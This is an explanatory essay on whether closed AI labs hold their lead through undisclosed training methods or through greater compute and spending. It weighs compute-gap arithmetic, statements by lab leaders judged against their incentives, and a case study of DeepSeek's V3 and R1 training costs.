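# Why closed AI labs lead: undisclosed methods or scale

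## The question, the two answers and the terms

A large language model is a program that learns to answer questions, write software and carry out longer pieces of work, first from a very large body of text and then from practice tasks. Training sets the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. A handful of companies train the strongest models, among them OpenAI (the GPT series), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). These companies are closed labs, meaning that they sell access to their best models but publish neither the weights nor the training recipe.

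Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and train them further. DeepSeek and Alibaba, both Chinese, are well-known developers of such models. But people can't learn from the weights which texts the developer used, how it filtered them or which experiments failed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, gave DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26.

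The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date, and closed labs have mostly held it. Open-weight models follow some months behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put the lag on cybersecurity tasks at six to seven months in October 2026 on its page *Leading AI companies*. People who accept that estimate still disagree about what causes the lag.

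### What the closed labs withhold

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them without training code and only 4 with fully open-source code. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not stated the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of the training run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found companies most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens to their models after release. Their average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

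Outsiders can estimate some of what is missing. Epoch AI, whose database the Stanford chapter uses, works out the computing power behind a model from the hardware and how the developer used it, or counts the operations from the model's design and data. Where neither method works, it can infer the figure by comparing the model's benchmark scores (results on standard tests) with those of models whose computing power it knows. These inferred figures can't be used to test whether computing power explains performance, because they are themselves based on performance.

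Secrecy alone is weak evidence that the secret is valuable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by international experts, acknowledges that companies sometimes have to protect trade secrets. But a company would guard a method that gave it a two-month lead about as closely as one that gave it a two-year lead. Companies also say little about copyright and licences in their training data, possibly for legal rather than technical reasons.

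### Undisclosed methods, scale, or both

One answer is that the closed labs have built up unpublished training techniques over years of experiments, the "secret sauce" of the dispute, and that a rival with the same chips and budget would still trail. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, show how much one technique can matter. Since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without the technique, according to its *Trends in AI* (2026).

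The other answer is scale, meaning what money buys: computing power, data, engineers and paid human expertise. On this account, useful methods leak or other labs rediscover them within months, as several did with reasoning models, but rivals cannot match the spending. According to Epoch AI, the computing power behind the leading language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, and no single method that anyone has described gives a gain near that size.

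Researchers who have tried to measure the split mostly find that both methods and scale contribute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to computing power. They also find differences in skill between companies, mainly in smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what followers can copy. It argues that computing power is the biggest factor, and that efficiency also matters but probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

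Few people attribute closed labs' lead entirely to undisclosed methods or entirely to scale. People disagree about how large an advantage the undisclosed methods give and how long they stay undisclosed.

### Compute, efficiency and copying

Researchers measure computing power, or compute, in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. **Training compute** is the number of operations in the run or runs that produce a released model. Mertens and colleagues calculate it as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI lists on its summary page, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

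**Research compute** is what a lab spends on experiments before and alongside the final training run, including experiments that fail. According to Epoch AI, experiments account for most of the compute spending at AI labs, even at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with small budgets. This complicates the choice between the two answers, because methods could matter a great deal and the richest lab could still find most of them because it can afford the most experiments.

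**Algorithmic efficiency** is how much performance a training recipe gets from a given amount of compute. An improvement is usually expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. A method that reaches an old score with half the FLOP has a gain of 2. **Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by that gain, so a lab that uses 10²⁶ FLOP with this method has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This puts spending and know-how on one scale, but it is a simplification because some methods give larger gains in larger runs.

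**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. In an early example that Epoch AI cites in an essay on software progress, a small model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation needs a teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier on its own, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. The compute used to train the teacher is also left out of the total for the new model, so a lab that has distilled a closed model can look more innovative than it is.

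### Proprietary data, which both sides claim

Training data does not fit neatly under either answer. Mertens and colleagues define "secret sauce" broadly enough to include high-quality datasets, teacher models and "engineering excellence". By that definition, better data is part of a lab's secret sauce, and labs do keep their data secret.

Training data are also for sale. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and related costs, according to Epoch AI's essay. Some of that goes on reinforcement-learning environments, which are automatically scored tasks on which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars a year by August 2025. A rival with enough money could buy the same data, and on that view data are another part of scale.

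A workable way to separate scale from method is to ask whether a rival could close the gap by spending money. Data that a rival could buy from the same vendor at the same price count here as scale. Knowing which data to order, what to discard and in what proportions to mix the rest counts as method. Some data, such as a lab's records of how its own customers use its models, fit neither category because no vendor sells them and they are not a technique. Anyone who counts all data as company skill will get a larger estimate of the contribution of undisclosed methods than someone who uses this test, even when both examine the same models.

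### From a gap in compute to a lag in months

Effective compute makes it possible to convert a disadvantage into time. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, and the follower always has 1/*G* of what the leader has. The follower reaches the leader's present level when growth has made up the factor *G*, that is, after *t* years, where *g* to the power *t* equals *G*. Taking logarithms gives

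lag in years = ln(gap in effective compute) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which gives a range of 4 to 6. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Together, these rates imply that compute is growing about 6 times a year at Anthropic and 4.5 times at OpenAI, but this is only a loose check on Epoch's estimate because the spending also covers serving customers.

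Efficiency growth is much harder to estimate. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The estimate of 3 comes from work on models from 2012 to 2023, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates it as 2.83. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites it alongside two others, one of about 3 and one of about 4, the latter from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

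With compute growing 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times a year. A follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the leader's compute therefore trails by ln 10 / ln 15 = 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 of a year, or about 10 months. A tenfold gap is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower with the same compute as the leader but methods a third as efficient trails by ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71 of a year, or about 5 months. That factor of 3 is a year's progress in methods, but the follower needs only about 5 months to make it up because its compute is growing too.

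The formula can also convert a lag into a gap. A lag of four months, a third of a year, implies a gap of only about 2.5 times (15 to the power of one third).

More recent estimates of efficiency growth are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on one scale of capability. It estimated how much capability extra compute adds from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and attributed the rest of the frontier's rise to efficiency. Its central estimate is 6× per year, but the result varies by Llama family, and the full range runs from 1× to 50×. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10×, with a range of 2× to 50×. The 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI looked only at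 the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute yet. That measures how fast followers reduce the compute they need, which is not quite the leader's growth rate used in the formula, so the last row below is best read as an extreme.

| Efficiency growth per year (compute growing 5×) | Lag with a tenth of the compute, equal methods | Lag with equal compute, lacking methods worth 3× | Gap that a four-month lag implies |
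|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10 months | 5 months | 2.5× |
| 6× | 8 months | 4 months | 3.1× |
| 10× | 7 months | 3.4 months | 3.7× |
| 60× | 5 months | 2.3 months | 6.7× |

Doubling the assumed growth of efficiency from 3 to 6 shortens each lag by only a fifth, so the disagreement among the estimates matters fairly little. Gaps in compute and methods multiply, so their lags add. A follower with a tenth of the compute that also lacks methods worth a factor of 3 has a total gap of 30 and trails by 15 months on the first row's assumptions.

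On the simple scale answer, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by eight to ten months. If it trails by only four, something besides scale must account for a factor of three or four in compute. The follower may have better methods than the leader, or it may have distilled the leader's model, which Epoch AI guesses could narrow a tenfold gap "several times". The tests may also overstate the follower's ability.

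The formula is crude because it assumes that performance depends only on effective compute and that the gap stays constant. It fails if the follower's compute grows more slowly than the leader's, because the lag then lengthens each year. It also ignores copying. A follower that learns the missing method doesn't have to wait for growth to close the gap, but it does have to train a new model. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for such a run. For a gap of 3 in methods, copying and growing therefore take about the same time, so a short lag alone isn't enough to tell which of them happened.

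### Where the two answers part

A lag in months measures the size of the gap but doesn't show its cause. Separating methods from scale requires cases where one changed and the other did not. In principle, the clearest case is a company with money but without the methods, but a rich latecomer usually hires researchers from the leaders, who bring some of the methods with them. If such a company fails to catch up, that is evidence against scale, but if it succeeds, either answer could explain it. On the mixed view, every event in the table closes part of a follower's gap, so the important thing to estimate is how much each one closes.

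| Event | If undisclosed methods explain the lead | If scale explains the lead |
|---|---|---|
| A closed lab's method leaks | Followers jump towards the frontier within about one training run, with no new chips | Followers gain a little, and most of the lag remains |
| A rich latecomer buys chips, data and engineers | It trails for as long as it lacks the methods, whatever it spends | It draws level soon after its data centres are running |
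| A follower has a tenth of the compute | It can match the leaders once it finds or learns the methods | It trails by roughly eight to ten months, and by more if the compute gap widens |
| Senior researchers leave for a rival | The rival improves sharply soon after they arrive | The rival gains little unless it also has the compute |

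## What people inside the labs have said, and what they stood to gain

People who work at the leading labs can see both the training methods and the bills, which outsiders have to infer, so their opinion on whether methods or scale matters more should count for a lot. But nearly all of them wanted investment, recruits, protection from spies or tighter limits on a competitor's chips when they gave it. Their statements are weak evidence if they would have made them whether or not they were true.

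Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence than self-serving ones, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a founder raising money for chips has a 95 per cent chance of telling investors that compute decides everything if that is true, and a 90 per cent chance if it is false. Hearing him say it multiplies the odds that it is true by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Now suppose an executive has a 20 per cent chance of admitting to a shrinking lead if the lead is shrinking, and a 2 per cent chance if it isn't. That admission multiplies the odds that the lead is shrinking by 10.

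Sincere insiders can still be wrong, and they know only their own lab's methods. Someone at OpenAI can compare OpenAI's methods with the published literature but not with Google's methods.

### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued for scale. At OpenAI he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he recalled its core factors as compute, model size, the quantity and quality of the data, and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces. He had also listed "symmetries", meaning that the network's design must suit its data, and "conditioning", meaning that the arithmetic must stay numerically stable.

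In February 2026 Patel asked him, in *Dario Amodei*, what the hypothesis had become now that labs rely so heavily on reinforcement learning. Amodei said he still held it, and that clever new techniques don't "matter very much". He said reinforcement learning improves with scale in the same way as the earlier stage of training on text, with each doubling of training adding roughly the same amount to the score. His list now included training time but not the model's size or symmetries. Amodei said in 2023 that he had never made the document public, so outsiders have only his two accounts of it.

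Both lists include methods, such as choosing a loss function and keeping the arithmetic stable, and labs have gained a good deal from improving them. But in Amodei's account, a better technique removes an obstacle that was stopping the compute from having its effect. He told Patel in 2023 that another invention as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would speed progress up but "probably not by that much".

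The scaling hypothesis was also a reason to invest in Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded. In a conversation that the venture-capital firm a16z published in September 2023, the investor Anjney Midha recalled asking how much Anthropic's founders needed to start. Amodei said "like $500", which Midha took to mean $500,000, until Amodei told him he meant $500 million. The same month, Amodei told Fortune (2023) that there was "almost no end" to the improvement from more compute, in an interview that also covered Amazon's investment in Anthropic. A founder in his position would have made these statements whether or not the hypothesis was true, so they add little evidence for it.

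The 2017 document is better evidence, because Amodei showed it to only a few people and so can't have been using it to raise money. He told Patel that he had been partly inspired by the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept his early work on the atomic bomb secret. The undisclosed insight was that scale works. A lab could use it to decide what to spend money on, and it was valuable because most of the field did not believe it. By 2023 Amodei thought the idea was much more widely accepted, so it can't explain a lead today.

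In the 2026 interview Amodei was no longer simply arguing for more spending. Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's cautious plans with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest technology companies were committing each year, and reported his explanation that a slight miscalculation could sink the company. When Patel pressed him on why he didn't buy more compute, Amodei gave a stylised example of a company that has $100 billion of compute a year and spends half of it on training. Raising that share to 70 per cent would make the training budget 1.4 times as large, but he thought the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

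If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a factor of 1.4 amounts to a lag of about six weeks. Amodei's answer is somewhat more credible because it contradicted the pitch he had made for years, although it also gave Anthropic an excuse for its caution.

In the same interview, he also conceded that know-how matters. He expected three or perhaps four companies to dominate, as in cloud computing, because entry takes both capital and expertise. He said a newcomer with $100 billion would also have to bet that it could do everything else the incumbents had learned to do. Patel objected that few technologies spread as fast as progress in AI algorithms. Amodei replied that some parts of AI research were not moving that fast, but he didn't say which. This claim served him too, because investors in an incumbent would like to hear that money alone can't buy a place at the frontier.

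### The Google memo

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document headed "We Have No Moat", a moat being a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Dylan Patel and Ahmad (2023) got the document from an anonymous person on a public chat server and published the full text on 4 May in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They said that they disagreed with it, as did other researchers they had asked. Fortune (2023) named Sernau as the writer after the leak.

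Sernau rejected both explanations of the lead. "We have no secret sauce," he wrote, and he also thought that very large models were slowing Google down. He pointed to what hobbyists and universities had done in the weeks since Meta's LLaMA model leaked in early March. They used low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a model by training a small add-on instead of all its weights and makes the update up to several thousand times smaller. A typical update cost about $100. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

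Sernau wanted Google to publish the weights of its smaller models and let outsiders build on them. He was writing to colleagues, not investors, and telling an employer that it has no advantage is not an obvious way to get ahead. He therefore had less to gain from his claim than executives have had from most of their public statements. But his case for giving models away relied on their not being worth much, so he wasn't disinterested either.

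Sernau was candid, but his evidence was weak. The cheap models all started from weights that someone else, usually Meta, had paid to train. Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, also learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so it was copying a stronger model's output. Sernau's best comparison with ChatGPT came from Koala, a Berkeley model. People preferred Koala or had no preference in more than half of the trials, a measure that counts ties in the smaller model's favour. This showed that followers could cheaply add conversational polish to an expensive base model. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said a couple of months later that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, as one would expect of the person in charge of the large models.

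The forecast also failed in the short run. Sernau wrote that the gap in quality was closing "astonishingly quickly". In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcaster Shawn Wang said that no open model came close to the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. The conversation appeared in August 2024, but the other guest, Alessio Fanelli, spoke of Meta's Llama 3 as still to come, so they must have recorded it before that model's release in April. Open developers had therefore still not matched GPT-4 about a year and a half after it finished training in August 2022.

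### Altman and Liang on leads that don't last

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the clearest admission against his company's interest. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January 2025, he said that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would have less of a lead than in previous years. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released its R1 reasoning model 11 days earlier. According to newspaper reports at the time, OpenAI was seeking as much as $40 billion from investors, which gave it a strong reason to claim that its lead was safe.

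Altman's admission that OpenAI's lead would shrink carries less weight for two reasons. DeepSeek had already visibly come close, so a denial would have hurt his credibility. He also didn't say why the lead would shrink. It could be because methods were spreading, competitors had bought enough compute, or they were training on OpenAI's outputs.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had made a similar prediction in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said that the moat a company gets from closed models is temporary, and that DeepSeek's problem was never money but the embargo on advanced chips. The first claim suited DeepSeek because it gives its weights away and wants to attract ambitious researchers. The second let him blame the American government for any shortfall.

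But Liang also said in that interview that the best Chinese models needed about twice the compute of the best foreign ones because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. That combined factor of four equals about six months of growth if effective compute grows 15 times a year. Liang couldn't see the closed labs' recipes, so the figure is only a competitor's estimate. Still, it is one of the few estimates of the gap in methods from an insider who had little to gain from making it large, since blaming the whole gap on chips would have been easier.

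### "$100 million secrets"

The best-known statement for the undisclosed-methods explanation also comes from Amodei, in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The Singju Post (2025) dates the talk to 11 March 2025. Asked what Anthropic wanted from the new administration, Amodei made six requests, including help against industrial espionage, particularly from China. He said that the labs' algorithmic secrets included "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and that people trying to steal them might be succeeding.

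The remark supported the request, because the government has no reason to guard secrets that are worth little. It is more credible than that suggests, because Amodei had said much the same in a 2023 podcast interview, when he was not petitioning the White House. He told Patel that some secrets were "like a one line equation" and that a state determined to steal Anthropic's weights would succeed. The second statement adds credibility too, because a company that markets its security to business customers gains nothing from it. In 2025 he made another awkward admission, that some thefts might already have succeeded.

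Amodei didn't explain how he arrived at $100 million. If he meant the compute that a secret saves, its effect on the lead depends on the size of the run. Saving $100 million on a $1 billion run means doing the same work with 10 per cent less compute. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.11, or roughly two weeks of lead if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Adding $100 million of effective compute to a $100 million run doubles it, which gives about three months of lead. He spoke of "many" secrets, and their gains multiply, so ten secrets that each save 10 per cent would give a gain of 2.9, or nearly five months.

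As labs spend more on larger training runs, the same percentage saving is worth more money. A secret method that saves a small percentage can therefore be worth a fortune and still explain little of the lead.

Earlier in the same talk, Amodei had argued for scale. He said the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year while spending was rising about tenfold. DeepSeek's cheap model fit this falling cost curve, he argued, as he had in an essay, and so did not refute scaling. He said more chips would still produce a better model, no matter how much costs fell through better methods. He used this argument to defend export controls, his first request.

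The two claims are consistent because effective compute depends on both methods and chips, and a lab can lose its advantage in one while keeping the other. Amodei's requests only make sense together if methods and chips both count, since stolen code would hardly matter if scale were everything, and China could do without the chips if methods were everything. But each claim supported something he was asking for, so their consistency doesn't make either one stronger evidence.

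### Aschenbrenner and Sutskever

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much larger claim for methods in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. He estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing roughly threefold a year, but he expected the next few breakthroughs to matter more than a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 10-fold advantage is a lead of about 10 months, and a 100-fold advantage is a lead of about 20. He wrote that labs were already developing these ideas and guarding them so poorly that China could take them.

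He was calling for much stricter security at the labs and, eventually, a government project to build advanced AI. OpenAI had dismissed him two months earlier, and he said a memo criticising its security was part of the reason. He was also starting an investment firm that would bet on rapid progress in AI. The claim suited his security proposals well, since ordinary company security would be enough if the secrets gave a lab a lead of only a few weeks.

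Reasoning models arrived three months after his essays and were the sort of breakthrough he had predicted, but other labs had their own within months. He was right that one method could be very valuable, though he seems to have overestimated how long a lab could keep it to itself. Other labs may have caught up so quickly partly because security reforms were slower than he wanted.

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He then started Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion and disclosed little about its work. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, he divided the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from then on. He said that making models another hundred times larger would help but wouldn't transform what they can do, and that something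 important would still be missing. He wouldn't describe his ideas for supplying it.

Sutskever's company can't outspend OpenAI or Google, so it has a future only if ideas matter more than budgets. He needs investors and recruits to believe this, and the claim serves him about as directly as the case for scale served Amodei when he was founding Anthropic. Even if Sutskever's claim were correct, it would tell us little about why closed labs lead now, because he was talking about methods that nobody has found yet.

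### Two views from outside the closed labs in 2026

By April 2026 some people at trailing labs were less optimistic than Liang had been. Epoch AI quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. Saying so was partly against his interest, because Zhipu sells models that compete with American ones, but a widening gap is also a good argument for more chips and more state support. Tang gave no cause in the quoted remark. Epoch AI mentioned it alongside the enormous American spending on data centres, which would support the scale explanation, but its own weak guess was that neither the compute gap nor the capability gap had changed much so far.

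Nathan Lambert helped to build the fully open OLMo models. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, he argued that the United States is losing its hold on the scientific ecosystem because its labs are closed (Lambert, 2026). Among his own reasons for building open models, he listed that it was a distinctive career path for someone who wasn't an AI insider.

His claim supports the case for funding the work he does, but it doesn't explain why closed labs lead. It implies that published research still contributes to frontier AI, because a country would lose little by withholding methods that nobody else needed.

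### What the labs stopped publishing

Publishing helps a lab recruit and build its reputation, so a decision to stop is harder to fake than a statement in an interview. In 2020, OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, and a breakdown of its training data. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset contents and training method, citing both competition and safety. Google published the size of PaLM, 540 billion parameters, in April 2022, but left out the size of PaLM 2 in May 2023.

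Papers on methods became scarcer as well. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff to hold back papers until the work had gone into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically valuable papers on generative AI by six months. DeepMind had been one of the more open labs. Wang said in the conversation that Schneider and Hauser published that it still released many papers, though not the models. He said OpenAI had given some detail on its image systems, while Anthropic published a lot about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but nothing about how it trained Claude.

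Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had published all its interpretability work, and that this work had no commercial value for about the first four years. Competitors couldn't use it to train a stronger model. Anthropic withheld work that they could use this way, evidently because it thought that work was worth protecting.

But the labs also withheld facts about scale. OpenAI stopped disclosing parameter counts, hardware and training compute at the same time as its techniques. If it had kept publishing its compute while hiding its methods, that would have been good evidence that it thought the methods were its advantage. The timing doesn't show whether methods or scale explain the lead either. Both companies stopped giving their models' sizes within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which fits commercial rivalry better than the discovery of any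 particular method.

In reinforcement learning, the undisclosed knowledge is itself about scale. Labs long ago published curves showing how a model's error falls as compute and data grow during training on text. Patel pointed out to Amodei in 2026 that no such law is publicly known for reinforcement learning. Amodei said that Anthropic sees a regular relationship across a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no figures. A lab that has the curve can decide how to divide its budget before it commits to a run, while a competitor without it has to pay for experiments to find it.

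Labs also restrict what their own staff know. Amodei recommended compartmentalisation in 2023, arguing that a company of 1,000 people in which everyone knows every secret is certain to contain a leaker and a spy. Compartmentalisation presumably slows research, because staff can't build on work they haven't heard about. A company would be unlikely to accept slower research to protect secrets it thought worthless, so the practice is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than the remark about $100 million.

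Some companies that publish their weights have also begun to restrict their releases. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but by April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed and to offer open versions "eventually". Lambert's lecture lists an open version of Meta's Muse Spark model. Its licence requires inference services, which run the model for paying customers, to make a separate agreement above a $20 million threshold. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence in June 2026, but two months later it released GLM-5.3 under terms that require a security review above $10 billion. By contrast, Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

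## DeepSeek's low-cost models as a case

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests, and said training it cost $5.6 million. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025. A week later Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that labs train on, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether the leading labs had needed so much hardware.

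DeepSeek also published its techniques, the hardware it trained on and the hours it used. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the training compute and its cost, which they can't do for a closed lab's model. DeepSeek did not release its training data.

### How DeepSeek built V3

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a network made up mostly of small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts in a layer and picks the eight with the highest scores. The compute needed for training depends on the 37 billion active parameters, but the others still add to what the model can store.

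If the router favours a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek (2024) instead added a small bias to each expert's routing score, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused.

Another saving came from attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier text. A model normally stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every earlier token, so memory use grows with the length of the text. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek had introduced with its previous model, stores one compressed vector per token and rebuilds the keys and values from it. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run, which also helped with R1 because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate millions of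 long answers.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which in theory doubles the speed. But one unusually large number can force the rest of its group onto a coarse scale, so that small values round to zero. To limit such errors, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the signals passing through the network, and added up the products at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

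DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. With V3's design, the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating, so DeepSeek's engineers rearranged the work to make the two overlap almost completely.

### How R1 learned to reason

For R1, DeepSeek (2025) used questions whose answers a program can check, including 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science. It first trained a version called R1-Zero, starting from V3 before V3 had any conversational training, and showed R1-Zero no human solutions.

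The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded those with the right answer. The training algorithm then scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely. After 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

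R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1 first on a few thousand readable examples, then with reinforcement learning, then on about 800,000 selected answers, and finally with more reinforcement learning.

R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5 against 75.7, and by much more on a test of recalling obscure facts, with 30.1 against 47.0. A model learns few new facts from practising on checkable problems, so R1's factual knowledge came mostly from the text used to train V3. A lab following with a smaller training run would be expected to do worse on factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from China.

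### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek estimated its training costs by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It left R1's cost out of the original paper and published it in September 2025, when the journal Nature printed a peer-reviewed version.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
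| V3, conversational training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The first three rows add up to the widely quoted $5.576 million for training V3. Training R1 from V3 added only $294,000, so headlines that gave that figure as the cost of a reasoning model left out V3, which accounted for 95 per cent of the total.

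The 2.664 million GPU hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 on text are plausible because they imply an achievable speed per chip. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that training. Spread over the reported hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, or roughly 17 per cent of the H800's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

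The total is still far below what it cost DeepSeek to be able to train these models. DeepSeek said that the V3 figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. One of those experiments tested 8-bit arithmetic on a model like V3's predecessor, which had about 21 billion active parameters. Training that model on a trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4 per cent of V3's total. DeepSeek also needed a 16-bit run for comparison, so testing a single design choice could take 8 per cent of the compute used for the final run. For R1, DeepSeek ran preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, and it left these out of the table too.

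The figure also excludes the cost of salaries, data collection and cleaning, failed runs and serving users. It leaves out the cost of the early R1-series model whose output was used in V3's conversational training. The rental price spreads the cost of a chip over its working life, but a company that owns its cluster has to pay for all 2,048 chips before it can train anything.

The $5.6 million cost of one run is therefore not comparable to the billions that American labs spend in a year on all their operations. The fair comparison is with the cost of one closed model's final run, which the labs have mostly not disclosed.

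### V3's compute against its rivals'

Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its figure for o1 is ten times larger, at 4 × 10²⁵, but it calls this a speculative guess. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little, so the figure is mainly a guess about GPT-4o's training compute. If that guess is based on GPT-4o's benchmark scores, it isn't independent evidence of how much compute OpenAI used.

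Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a firmer comparison because Meta published its size and how much data it was trained on. The model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all active on every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11.5 times V3's total. V3 still did better in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which combined four tests of that period into one score and gave Llama 86, V3 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5.

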